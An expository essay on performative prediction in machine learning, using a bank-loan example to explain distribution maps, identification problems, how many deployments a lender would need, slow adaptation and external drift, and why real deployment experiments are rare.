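# Why real-world experiments on performative prediction are rare

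## Performative prediction and the experiment it calls for

A prediction is performative when using it changes what it predicts. A navigation app that recommends a side road because it predicts little traffic there can send enough drivers to clog it. A forecast of a hurricane's path is not performative, because it may lead a city to evacuate but doesn't change the path. Machine-learning researchers adopted the term in 2020 for models whose use changes the data collected afterward. For example, a video recommendation leads to clicks, and a crime forecast can redirect the police patrols that deter crime.

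The standard example is a bank loan, from the paper that founded the field, *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021; first version 2020). Suppose a bank has records of past borrowers. Each record lists features, such as income, debts and payment history, and an outcome, which is whether the borrower defaulted. The bank trains a model on these records to give each new applicant a score, the estimated chance of default. The bank charges higher interest rates to applicants with higher scores. But a higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so a high score increases the risk it estimates.

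Applicants also respond to the model. They hear what raises a score, and they pay down a credit card or change the timing of their payments shortly before they apply. Their scores improve, though their chance of default may be unchanged.

These are separate channels, and they call for different studies. The effect of the interest rate is outcome performativity, in which the prediction changes a person's outcome but not their recorded features. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) describes it with a probability p*(x, ŷ), the chance of the outcome for someone with features x who receives the prediction ŷ. This probability doesn't depend on anyone else's score. The applicants' efforts to look better are strategic adaptation, which falls outside the paper's definition because it changes the features. A high interest rate can hurt borrowers who don't know that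 a model exists, but people have to learn something about the model to adapt strategically. They then respond to its general rule as well as to their own score.

The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model into use. It might be able to account for the interest-rate effect by predicting default separately for each rate it could charge, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues suggest in their February 2026 survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. They think strategic adaptation is harder to fix because it breaks the correlations the model learned from the old records.

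Social scientists worried about such feedback long before machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a public economic forecast with enough authority would upset the events it forecast. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour of failure, and contrasted it with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by astronomers' predictions. Then Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon in the same year, showed that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it brings about. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved economy a correct forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of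 data. These writers all reasoned from an assumed public response, and learning how people actually respond to a given forecast still requires observation.

### From a fixed distribution to a map

Ordinary supervised learning, which trains a model on examples with known outcomes, assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the deployed model. The parameters θ determine a model's behaviour, and z = (x, y) represents one applicant's features and outcome. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of z that follows the model's deployment. D includes both channels of the loan example because D(θ) covers features and outcomes together.

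A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the distribution that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E over z from D(θ) of ℓ(z; θ)

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on a single case. The symbol θ occurs twice, because the model shapes the data and then makes predictions about them. Perdomo and colleagues separate the two roles with what they call the decoupled performative risk:

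DPR(φ, θ) = E over z from D(φ) of ℓ(z; θ)

The model φ shaped the data, and θ is the model evaluated on that data. Performative risk is the case where they are the same model, PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ).

A model θ_PS is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so no other θ has a lower DPR(θ_PS, θ). The performative optimum is the model with the lowest PR(θ). Repeated retraining is the usual practice of deploying a model, collecting the new data, fitting the best model to them and deploying that one. Once this process reaches a stable model, further retraining does not change it.

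Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and if D(θ) changes slowly enough as θ changes. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. The bank chooses its own loss, so it can check mathematically whether the loss is smooth and strongly convex. But it has to observe how applicants behave to find out whether D(θ) changes slowly enough.

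### Why the old test set misleads

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin, an example that can easily be adapted to loans. Suppose applicants have either weak or strong credit histories. When everyone pays the same interest rate, 70% of the weak group and 30% of the strong group default. Real default rates are far lower, but these make the arithmetic easy. Now suppose the bank sets each applicant's interest rate by their score, which is their predicted chance of default. For every ten percentage points the score is above 50%, the higher interest rate adds two points to the applicant's actual chance of default, and for every ten points below 50%, the lower rate subtracts two.

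A model trained on the old records scores the weak group at 70%. Once the bank uses it, 74% of that group default. The bank retrains, the score rises to 74%, and defaults rise to 74.8%. After a few more rounds, the score and the default rate both settle at 75%, and the model that gives this score is the stable model. The formula for the optimum gives a score of 83% instead. The strong group's numbers mirror these around 50%. The table compares the three models by average squared error.

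| Model | Score for the weak group | Defaults in that group under the model | Error on the old records | Error on the model's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old records | 70% | 74% | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| Performative optimum | 83% | 77% | 0.228 | 0.183 |

The three models' ranking on the old records is the reverse of their ranking after deployment. A test set, the past data a developer holds back from training to check the model, estimates DPR(φ, θ), where φ is the lending rule in force when the records were created. A larger test set would not fix this, because it would only estimate DPR(φ, θ) more precisely, and the bank wants DPR(θ, θ).

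The optimum in the last row overstates the weak group's risk, at 83% against an actual 77%. It has the lowest loss because the interest rates it sets push the two groups' default rates apart, which makes defaults easier to predict. In their review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the data as they stand. Weak applicants fare worst under this model. A bank that chose its loss to keep defaults low would arrive at a different model.

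In this example the test error was too high, because the predictions partly fulfilled themselves. Strategic adaptation tends to make it too low. *Performative Prediction made practical* (ICLR Blogposts) describes an engineer whose loan model passes its tests and works well for some weeks, until repeat applicants learn to adjust their finances just enough to get approved. When both effects are present, a developer cannot tell in advance whether the test error is too high or too low.

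The bank can at least check whether its model is stable by fitting a new model to data collected under the current one and seeing whether the new model does better on those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data collected under a stable model never contradict it. But passing this check is only weak evidence that a model is good. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) constructed a case in which a predictor is stable and perfectly calibrated, meaning its predictions match the outcomes that follow, yet its performative risk is at least as high as that of any alternative in the comparison. To find out that a better model exists, the bank needs data from models it has not deployed.

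### The experiment that would answer the question

The direct remedy is to deploy them. In the ideal experiment the bank picks a number of models, θ₁ to θₖ, that differ enough to matter to borrowers. It assigns each at random to its own population, say a cluster of towns, comparable to the others and far enough away that applicants under one model do not pick up tips from applicants under another. It then lends by that model alone until the population settles, meaning that neither the features people present nor their default rates still shift in response. Finally it records everyone's features, score, interest rate and outcome. (A bank that turns some applicants away has a further gap, since nobody observes whether they would have defaulted.)

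Separate populations matter because of external drift, which is change that the model did not cause. If the bank tried its models one after another on the same customers and a recession began halfway through, the later models would look worse because of the recession. Perdomo and colleagues' framework doesn't account for external drift, since it assumes that the same model produces the same distribution whenever it is deployed.

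The bank would then have a sample from each of D(θ₁), …, D(θₖ), which it could use to fill in a k-by-k grid of DPRs. Each row corresponds to one deployment, and each column to a model evaluated on the data from that deployment. The diagonal entries are the performative risks, and the smallest belongs to the best model among those tried. A model passes the stability check against the others if its diagonal entry is the lowest in its row. The bank can fill in the off-diagonal cells without further deployments, because it can run any model on records it already has.

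The bank can only partly separate the two channels. If applicants in different towns began alike and now present different features, they have adapted to their towns' models. But if applicants with the same recorded features default at different rates, the interest rate may be the cause, or some applicants may have reached those features by gaming the score and be riskier than others with the same record. To distinguish these explanations, the bank would have to know applicants' features beforehand or vary the interest rate independently of the score.

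A much smaller experiment is enough when outcome performativity is the only kind present. The features don't change and each outcome depends on the person's own prediction, so the bank can vary predictions between applicants within a single town. Kim and Perdomo proved that data with randomly assigned decisions are enough to learn near-optimal decision rules for many losses at once. Such data have coverage, meaning that otherwise similar people receive different predictions, which the records of a single deployed model usually lack. The experiment still has to be large enough. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) tested a method that compares outcomes between groups given different predictions, and found settings where the allotted interventions were too few to detect any effect.

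### The claim that nobody has run it

Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the full version of this experiment and write: "Insofar as we are aware, no existing works have taken this path." They give two main reasons why real-world experiments are difficult. One is deployment lock-in, which means that once a model is in use, the deployer can observe only the response to that model. The other is adaptation time, since borrowers may take years to change their finances before they reapply. Collecting the data could also be very expensive, or unethical. Most researchers have therefore used semi-synthetic data, which combine a real dataset with an invented rule for how people respond, as Perdomo and colleagues did in 2020.

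They also question how useful a recorded map would be. It would cover only the models that someone had tried, which probably would not include the stable model or the optimum, and it would tie later researchers to the same model architecture, because θ is defined only within it. These are reasons not to use such a dataset as a benchmark for algorithms. They matter less if the aim is to learn whether, and how strongly, applicants respond, because two well-chosen models could answer much of that question.

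So the claim concerns only a dataset that records a distribution map from real deployments. An experiment that varied predictions for individuals, or compared people before and after one model was deployed, could measure a performative effect without refuting the claim. Kehrenberg and colleagues make a partial exception for outcome performativity and cite two studies with real data, one on treatment allocation with strategic agents and one on public schools in Wisconsin. They note that performative prediction was not the main focus of either study and that neither dataset is public.

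The claim also concerns only work that uses the name "performative prediction". Economists, medical researchers and people who study online platforms have run related experiments without using that name, and the idea has had other names before. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter on Merton's concept, lists later versions such as Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and "Barnesian performativity". Searches by name can therefore miss relevant experiments. Fybish and Susnjak (2026) began their review, *When Predictions Shape Reality*, with database queries built on the words "performative" and "prediction", which returned 724 records, and ended with 84 works. Their running examples are hospital models that predict readmission and death. A trial in which doctors received such predictions for some patients and not for others would bear directly on performativity, but those queries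 would miss it unless the paper used the word "performative".

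## What data from one deployed model can reveal

A bank that uses one model to make lending decisions collects data without running an experiment. Each loan adds a record of the applicant's features, score and interest rate, and eventually of whether they repaid. After some years the bank may have millions of records, but because of deployment lock-in, they all show how people respond to the same model.

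Suppose 10,000 borrowers have identical recorded features. The model predicts a 30% chance of default for each, the bank charges them all a high interest rate, and 3,000 default. Two explanations fit this result. The high rate may have caused half of the defaults, in which case only 15% of the group would default at a low rate. Or the rate may have had no effect, in which case 30% would default at any rate the bank offered.

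A lower rate would prevent 1,500 defaults in world A but only reduce the bank's interest income in world B. The bank's records are the same in both worlds. If it lent to another million such borrowers at the high rate, it would know the 30% figure more precisely but learn nothing about the effect of the low rate, because nobody in the group has paid it. Perhaps only 5% of the customers who did pay the low rate defaulted. But the bank offered them that rate because they had better credit histories, so the history, the rate or both could explain why more of them repaid.

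Statisticians call this a problem of identification. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind at hand would leave only one possible value for it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when the effect of a prediction is identifiable under outcome performativity. They write the quantity the bank wants as

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

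This is the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" indicates setting the prediction rather than merely observing it. Most deployed models are fixed functions of the features, ŷ = f(x), so the records contain only one ŷ for each x. The bank therefore sees P(y | x, ŷ) only at that value, a problem called lack of coverage.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that M is not identifiable from such records without further assumptions. Let h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)). This function does not depend on ŷ and always returns the outcome under the current model, so it fits the records exactly as well as M does. The argument generalizes the example of the two worlds, where h describes world B if world A is the real one.

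They also showed what happens when an analyst overlooks this. Using census data on income, they simulated outcomes that were a linear function of each person's features plus a multiple of the model's prediction for that person. Then they trained a second model to predict the outcome from the features and the first model's prediction. Even with 200,000 training examples, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, because the first model was a fixed linear function of the features. When they replaced the first model with a different one, the second model made large errors, no matter how weakly the predictions affected the outcomes. It did worse than a model that ignored the predictions.

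### Why accuracy is no test for feedback

Even when lending based on a model's scores changes who defaults, this feedback may not show up as prediction error. In both worlds, the model gives a score of 30% and 30% of the group default. In world A, the score is right only because the bank acted on it. If the bank had charged the low rate, 15% would have defaulted, half the predicted rate.

Perdomo showed that this holds beyond a single example. Under outcome performativity, a forecaster can always find predictions that stay calibrated after deployment, however outcomes respond to them, even if outcomes jump when a prediction crosses a threshold. The forecaster may have to randomise, but needs about as much data as for an ordinary prediction problem with no feedback. Good calibration is therefore compatible with feedback of any strength and can't be evidence that there is none. Someone who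 looked only at the resulting data might conclude that the model was, in Perdomo's words, "just a great predictor" and miss its effect on the outcomes.

Perdomo's proof that such a predictor can also be very bad uses an invented event. The event's chance is one percentage point above the published forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% is one point too low half the time and one point too high the other half. The two forecasts are so close that these errors cancel in any calibration test that varies smoothly with the forecast. The average squared error is about 0.25, no better than guessing at a coin toss. A forecaster who always announced 0% would see the event happen 1% of the time and have an average squared error of 0.01, but the first forecaster's data contain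 no evidence of this.

External drift can also reduce accuracy, so a fall in accuracy is not a reliable sign of feedback either. A recession would make the bank's scores too low in world B as well.

### What could separate the two worlds

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found several conditions under which data from one model identify M, but all of them require the bank to have logged its predictions. Without the scores, their effect is mixed into the relation between features and defaults, so that relation changes whenever the model does. In the loan example of the previous section, each ten points of score raised the default rate by two points. If a new model scores someone 20 points lower, a forecast fitted to the old records will be four points too high for that person. A bank that kept the old model and the features it used at the time could recompute the scores, unless it had added noise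 to the scores. According to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, benchmark datasets rarely include predictions.

The most direct condition is random noise in the predictions, which gives similar people different scores. The bank then learns about the scores that the noise could have given each person. If the noise moves scores by at most five points, the bank can evaluate a new model that stays within five points of the old one, but not a model that halves the group's score.

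Rounded predictions can also be enough. Suppose the bank charges a low interest rate to everyone with a score below 20% and a high one to everyone else. Applicants at 19.9% and 20.1% are nearly the same, but they pay different interest rates. If the default rate climbs smoothly with the score and then jumps from 18% to 22% at the cut-off, the higher interest rate is the likely cause of the jump. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works only if the bank applies the cut-off strictly, enough borrowers score close to it, and nothing else that affects default changes at that point. Strategic adaptation would spoil the comparison, because some people just below 20% would have worked to get there.

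The jump measures the effect only for people near the cut-off. The borrowers in the two worlds have a score of 30%, so to learn anything about the effect on them, the bank must assume that features and interest rate contribute separately, so that the high rate adds the same four points for everyone. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' proof that all of M is identifiable depends on this assumption.

The remaining condition is that the deployed model is overparameterised, which here means more complex than the direct relation between features and outcome. Let x be an applicant's debt on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the score is 0.1x + 0.1x² and the default rate is 0.25x + 0.05x². If the direct effect of debt on default is linear, the squared term in the default rate must have come through the score. That term is half the size of the squared term in the score, so each extra point of score adds half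 a point to the default rate. The bank can estimate this without changing how it lends. But if the direct effect of debt is slightly curved, the records could look the same even if the score had no effect. The data can't rule that out, so the estimate depends entirely on the assumption of linearity. This condition therefore provides much weaker evidence than random predictions or a sharp cut-off.

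In the census simulations, any one of these conditions was enough to prevent the failure described above. The second model became as accurate under a new predictor as a model trained on that predictor's own data, and even a little noise in the predictions was enough. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues built the data to satisfy the conditions, so the results confirm the theory but don't show that real lending data satisfy them. With 5,000 training examples, the errors grew as the new predictor became more different from the old one. The researchers advise deployers to change a model in small steps and not to trust the estimate for a very different model.

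A deployer can also create the variation before it has committed to a model. Gower-Winter and Krempl designed their test for organisations that are still collecting training data.

All these results concern one person's prediction and that person's outcome. They exclude interference, in which one borrower's interest rate affects another's chance of default, for example through a shared household or a local business. With interference, changing one applicant's score can have a different effect from making the same change to everyone's.

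### How many models the bank would have to deploy

The results also assume that the features stay fixed. If applicants adapt strategically, they respond to the general rule, and the bank can learn about that response only by changing the rule. The number of rules it has to try depends on how complicated the response is.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, studied a simple case in which the model's coefficients shift the data linearly. The average features under model θ are then

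μ(θ) = b + Mθ

where b is the average when all the coefficients are zero. M is now a table of slopes, each of which gives the change in one average feature per unit of one coefficient.

Suppose the model has a single coefficient, the weight it puts on credit-card debt. Each deployment gives the bank one point on a graph of applicants' average debt against that weight. Many lines pass through one point, so the bank needs a second deployment to find the slope. With two coefficients the graph is a plane, and the bank needs three points that are not in a line to determine it. With d coefficients, the bank must find d slopes and one intercept for each feature. Each deployment supplies one average per feature, so the bank needs at least d + 1 deployments, or at least twelve for a credit model with eleven coefficients.

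The weights of the twelve models also have to vary in enough independent directions. If the bank only scaled all the weights up and down together, it could estimate the slope in that direction alone. With only eleven deployments, however well chosen, more than one table of slopes would fit the averages perfectly. More applicants per deployment would make each average more precise but would not reduce the number of deployments needed.

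Records from before the model was in use can count as one of the twelve deployments, provided that external drift hasn't changed the population since. Twelve are enough if the response is linear, but they can't be used to check whether it is, because a linear map will fit any twelve suitable points exactly. If the response also includes a squared term for each coefficient, the bank needs 23 deployments. If the coefficients can interact in pairs as well, it needs 78. After each deployment, the bank has to wait for the population to settle.

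These counts are based on the assumption that every coefficient matters to applicants, which is probably too pessimistic. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite a remark by Izzo and co-authors that people are unlikely to react to a model's exact parameters unless most of those people are data scientists. Applicants may react to a few broad facts, such as how heavily card debt counts and how strict the bank is. If there are two such facts and the response to them is linear, three deployments would be enough. But the bank would have to know which two facts matter, and it could easily be wrong.

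Even a record of all twelve deployments would have the limits that Kehrenberg and colleagues object to. To draw conclusions about untried models, the bank would need a theory of how the data changes between the twelve it tried. The record also couldn't include a decision tree, because it is indexed by eleven coefficients that a tree doesn't have. That matters less if people respond only to the model's predictions. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe work by Mofakhami and co-authors in which two models with the same outputs always produce the same data. The bank could then index its records by predictions instead, and researchers could use them for any kind of model.

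### Filling the gaps with an assumed response

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic proposed estimating the linear shift and calculating the best model from it. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) extends this to other kinds of response and examines what happens if the assumed response is wrong. In this method, the deployer first tries a range of models and records the data that follow. It then chooses a family of possible distribution maps, with an adjustable parameter β, and finds the β that best fits the records. Computing the model with the lowest performative risk under the fitted map then takes computing time but no new data.

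A strong assumption about how applicants respond can greatly reduce the number of deployments needed. Suppose each applicant weighs a better score against an effort that grows with the square of the change they make. If the score is linear with weights θ, every applicant's features move by βθ, and β is the only unknown. The bank could estimate β by comparing average features before and after a single deployment. But the assumption also implies that applicants find it as easy to raise their income as to pay down a credit card, once both are on the same scale. A bank that doubted this would need a separate β for each feature.

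The method has two sources of error. Statistical error comes from having too few data to find the best β, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Misspecification error comes from a family that doesn't contain the true map, and no amount of data removes it. Lin and Zrnic measure each as the largest gap it causes in the performative risk of any model, and they prove that

PR(chosen model) − PR(optimum) ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

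The factor of two arises because the method can underestimate the risk of the model it selects and overestimate the risk of the true optimum.

Lin and Zrnic illustrate misspecification with a coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast θ. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.2θ², but the forecaster assumes a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. After collecting plenty of data on forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the forecaster finds β = 0.25 and calculates that the best forecast is 0.75, with a 68.75% chance of heads and a squared error of 0.219. Deploying that forecast produces exactly these results. But the true optimum is a forecast of 1, which has an error of 0.200. The deployment doesn't reveal the mistake because, with these numbers, the fitted line and the true curve happen to cross at 0.75.

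The guarantee also has limited practical use. If 5% of applicants behave in ways that the assumed response doesn't cover, and the loss on a single case is at most 1, Lin and Zrnic's more detailed bound allows an excess risk of up to 0.2. The models in the previous section's loan table had performative risks between 0.183 and 0.194, so a bound of 0.2 couldn't help the bank choose among them. The actual excess risk may be far smaller. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the same kind of bound to defend the method, but only where misspecification is small.

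For many families, the statistical error is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so it halves when n quadruples. But n is the number of data points, and the theorem requires the deployer to draw a new model at random for each one. It therefore doesn't cover a bank that has data on 100,000 borrowers but has used only twelve models.

Lin and Zrnic tested the method on simulated responses. When the assumed family was right, the excess risk fell quickly towards zero. When they added curvature that the family left out, the excess risk fell just as quickly but levelled off above zero. Methods that assumed no form for the response improved much more slowly. Lin and Zrnic acknowledge that their approach may be of little use to someone who knows almost nothing about how people respond, which is the position of a bank that has only ever deployed one model.

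### Ruling out models without deploying them

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) makes a weaker assumption. It limits how fast the data can change as the model changes, without specifying the form of the response. It treats the choice of model as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and learns about each only by playing it. Each deployment gives the bank a sample from the whole distribution D(θ), whereas an ordinary bandit method would use only the model's performative risk. With that sample, the bank can calculate how any other model θ′ would have done on those same people.

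The result is DPR(θ, θ′). It differs from the performative risk of θ′ only because people would respond differently if the bank deployed θ′. Jagadeesan and colleagues bound the difference:

|PR(θ′) − DPR(θ, θ′)| ≤ L × ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two models, ε is the most the data distribution can move per unit of that distance, and L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

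Suppose the deployed model has a performative risk of 0.19, another model has a loss of 0.26 on the deployed model's data, and the right-hand side of the formula is 0.03. The other model's performative risk must then lie between 0.23 and 0.29, so the bank can discard it without deploying it. If the loss had been 0.20, the range would have been 0.17 to 0.23, and the bank would have to deploy that model, or one close to it, to find out which is better. The algorithm repeats this with finer and finer distinctions until only models close to the optimum remain. If there is no feedback, ε is zero and one deployment is enough to compare every model, apart from sampling error.

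Even with feedback, the number of deployments needed can be very large. After T deployments, the gap between the algorithm's choice and the optimum shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(d+2)), where d is at most the number of coefficients. With eleven coefficients, halving the gap could take 2¹³, or 8,192, times as many deployments. In easier problems, where few models come close to the optimum, d is smaller. If the response is linear, Jagadeesan and colleagues can estimate the slopes directly, and four times as many deployments are enough to halve the average gap.

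The algorithm also needs ε as an input. If the rate affects nobody's repayment and nobody adapts, as in world B, ε is zero, and the bank can rank every model it might use from its existing records. In world A, ε is larger than zero, and the same records may rule out very few models. The bank can't determine ε from one model's data, because those data are identical in both worlds. It will deploy many models unnecessarily if its guess is too high, and may discard the best model without trying it if its guess is too low.

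## How slow adaptation lengthens an experiment and obscures its result

Each of those deployments also takes time. The distribution D(θ) describes applicants who have finished responding to a model, and the standard framework doesn't specify how long that takes. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that borrowers may need years, while traffic probably settles within hours after navigation apps start to recommend a different route. A deployer could skip the wait if it had a good simulation of its applicants. If it has to learn from real people instead, it might need an impractically long time to find a good model, and Kehrenberg and colleagues say they "know of no solution to this problem."

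### How much of the response is visible

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, added time to the framework. They replaced the distribution map with a transition map, Tr, which depends on the current data as well as the model:

Q(t) = Tr(Q(t−1); θ)

Q(t) is the distribution of the data in period t. If the bank keeps the same model and Q stops changing, the population has settled, and its distribution is D(θ). But applicants could swing between two patterns forever under an unchanged model, and then there would be no D(θ) to measure. Brown and colleagues rule this out by assuming that any two populations facing the same model become more alike by at least a fixed proportion each period. Every starting population then ends up in the same settled state.

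The simplest transition map of this kind is geometric decay:

Q(t) = λQ(t−1) + (1 − λ)D(θ)

The share of the old distribution that remains after each period is λ, a number between 0 and 1. After t periods, λ^t of the original distribution is left, so the bank sees a share 1 − λ^t of the full shift.

If λ is 0.9 a month, 27% of the shift is visible after three months and 90% after 22. Running the twelve deployments from the previous section one after another, for 22 months each, would take 22 years. Each sample would still contain a tenth of the previous distribution, and cutting that to a hundredth would take 44 years in all. Twelve separate towns, each with its own model, could run the deployments at the same time and finish in 22 months.

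### Why an early reading misleads

A deployer who measures only the first month's response to save time can't tell how far to scale it up. Suppose a bank deploys a model that rewards low credit-card balances, and the share of applicants with a low balance rises by one percentage point in the first month. The table shows two populations that fit this observation.

| Months after deployment | Rise if λ = 0.9 and the full shift is 10 points | Rise if λ = 0.5 and the full shift is 2 points |
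|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 22 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

After two months the columns differ by 0.4 points. If the bank receives 10,000 applications a month and about a fifth of them show low balances, chance alone typically moves the monthly figure by that much. By the sixth month the difference is clear, so a few months of data might be enough if the response follows geometric decay.

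People adapt at different speeds, so a shift that has almost stopped may be far from complete. Brown and colleagues describe populations in which some groups get information and resources later than others. Suppose half of a ten-point shift comes from applicants who close half of their remaining gap each month (λ = 0.5), and half from applicants who close only 2% of it (λ = 0.98). After six months the share of low balances has risen by 5.5 points, and the next month adds only about 0.1. The bank could conclude that the population has settled, but it would need more than six years to see nine of the ten points. A short experiment would mostly miss the less informed applicants, so it could also give a wrong picture of who responds.

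The most reliable way to learn the speed of adaptation is to leave a model in place and watch how people respond, as a few online platforms have done. In *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (2022), Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues instead estimated λ from existing records of SFpark, a pilot scheme in which San Francisco adjusted parking prices block by block to keep 60% to 80% of spaces occupied. Here the price plays the role of the model, and occupancy is the response. Their estimates of λ for eight blocks range from 0.793 to 0.996 per week.

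These estimates are hard to believe as measurements of how fast drivers adapt. The lowest and highest are for neighbouring blocks of Folsom Street, and imply that drivers complete 90% of their response in ten weeks on one block and in eleven years on the other. The method is also circular, because Ray and colleagues treated occupancy in the last week before each price change as the settled response to the old price. But the city changed prices about every eight weeks, and with λ = 0.959, the estimate for one block near Fisherman's Wharf, only 28% of the response would have appeared by then. Random or seasonal changes in occupancy may also have pushed the estimates towards 1.

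### Outcomes arrive later still

The bank sees applicants' features when they apply but must wait to learn who defaults. If it records whether each borrower defaults within two years, someone who borrows in month 22 has no recorded outcome until month 46.

The effect of this label delay depends on how the bank chooses its models. If it chooses all twelve in advance, it can deploy the next one while it waits for the outcomes, and the delay adds only two years to the 22. If it chooses each model based on the previous results, as the algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues does, each round takes 46 months and twelve rounds take 46 years. Missed payments in the first few months would provide an earlier signal, but a model could change early missed payments without changing defaults by the same proportion.

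The bank never observes outcomes for the applicants it rejects. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted applicants can mislead the bank and undermine the guarantee that retraining converges to a stable model. Records of people whom earlier models accepted can narrow the uncertainty over time, but only under an assumed limit on how much the relation between features and default can change. Even when applicants adapt slowly, the bank therefore needs to know something in advance about how they will respond.

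### Learning before the population settles

A deployer that only wants a stable model doesn't have to wait for the population to settle before retraining. Brown and colleagues compared retraining every period with keeping each model until the population has nearly settled. Under similar conditions, both schedules converge to a stable model and its settled distribution. The guaranteed convergence is also much faster when retraining every period. Coming within a distance δ of the stable pair takes a number of periods proportional to log(1/δ), compared with (log(1/δ))² for the other schedule. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, drop all conditions on the distribution map. They prove that a learning algorithm converges to stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

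But a bank that follows these schedules observes the settled response to only its last model, which isn't enough to find the optimum.

Brown and colleagues also give an example in which retraining diverges even though the first period's response suggests it will converge. The outcome in each period is 1, plus 0.6 times the previous outcome, plus 0.6 times the current forecast. Raising the forecast by one unit raises the outcome by 0.6 in the first period, but if the forecast stays at the higher level, the effect grows to 1.5.

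To find the optimum, Ray and colleagues hold each model for several periods and then adjust it, without waiting for the population to settle completely. The influence of earlier models shrinks as λ^n over n periods, and they wait until it is small compared with the other errors in the estimate. They prove that the total time needed is then the same as for a population that responds at once, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes geometric decay, and the deployer needs to know λ, or an upper bound on it, to decide how long to wait.

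Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, try to avoid the wait altogether. Their method changes the model every period and estimates two slopes from the record so far. One, a, is the immediate effect of the model on the average features. The other, b, is the share of any change that carries over to the next period. A permanent change to the model then has an effect of a in the first period, a + ab by the second and a + ab + ab² by the third. In the long run this adds up to

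a / (1 − b)

Suppose a heavier weight on card debt lowers applicants' average debt by $100 in the first month. If b is 0.9, the eventual fall is $1,000. The bank can calculate this without keeping the heavier weight in place for years, but if it estimates b as 0.95, it will predict a fall of $2,000. The slower the population adapts, the closer b is to one and the more a small error in b changes the prediction.

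With many coefficients and features, a and b become tables of slopes. For a model with eleven coefficients that affect eleven average features, the method needs at least 22 earlier deployments to estimate these slopes. At one deployment a month, that takes about as long as waiting for 90% of the response to a single model. The method also adds random changes to the model so that the record covers every direction in which the model could move. In one simulation, the influence of the population's earlier state took 64 periods to fall by 99%, but the method still came close to the best possible result within 50 deployments.

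That simulated population satisfied the method's assumptions. Izzo and colleagues assume that the data keep a known general form, such as a bell curve with an unknown average, that the transition map is smooth, and that every starting point leads to the same settled state. They also assume that the current averages and the model are enough to predict the next period's averages. The population with fast and slow applicants would break this last assumption if the bank recorded only the overall share of low balances, because that share doesn't show how many slow applicants have adapted. A bank can't check such an assumption from a few months of data, so using the method to avoid some of the waiting means assuming that applicants respond in a particular way.

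### External drift

The transition map also has to stay the same throughout the experiment. Over 22 months, and certainly over 22 years, the economy, the law and the population all change. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of an ageing population, which changes the patients a hospital sees whether or not the hospital uses a predictive model.

Suppose people are gradually borrowing less on credit cards for reasons unrelated to the bank, and this raises the share of low balances by 0.1 points a month. After 22 months the drift is 2.2 points, more than the entire response in the right-hand column of the table. A shorter experiment would reduce the drift, but it would also miss more of the response if applicants adapt slowly.

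This can badly distort an estimate, as it seems to have done with the parking data. On the block near Fisherman's Wharf, the price rose from $3 to $4.25 an hour over the pilot and occupancy fell from about 61% to 41%. Ray and colleagues attributed the whole fall to the price. They did the same calculation for two blocks of Hawthorne Street and found that occupancy moved in the same direction as the price. Drivers are unlikely to prefer more expensive parking, so other changes in demand probably outweighed the effect of the price there. Such changes could have affected the block near Fisherman's Wharf too.

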